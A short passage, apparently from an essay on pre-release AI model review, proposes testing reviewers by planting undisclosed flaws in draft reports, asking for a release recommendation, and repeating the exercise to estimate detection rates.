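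The researchers should also ask each reviewer whether the company should release the model, and include cases in which the flaws make release clearly wrong. A reviewer who finds six small flaws but recommends release could do more harm than one who finds only the flaw that makes release wrong.

Volunteers in an experiment would know that they were looking for planted flaws, and no company's launch would depend on what they found. A developer could get closer to real conditions by planting a few flaws in a draft before sending it to reviewers. The reviewers would agree to this in advance but wouldn't know which drafts had planted flaws. A third party would keep a list of the flaws and make sure they were all removed before publication. If a draft had three planted flaws and the reviewers found them all, their true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, so the developer would have to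 repeat the exercise over several reports.
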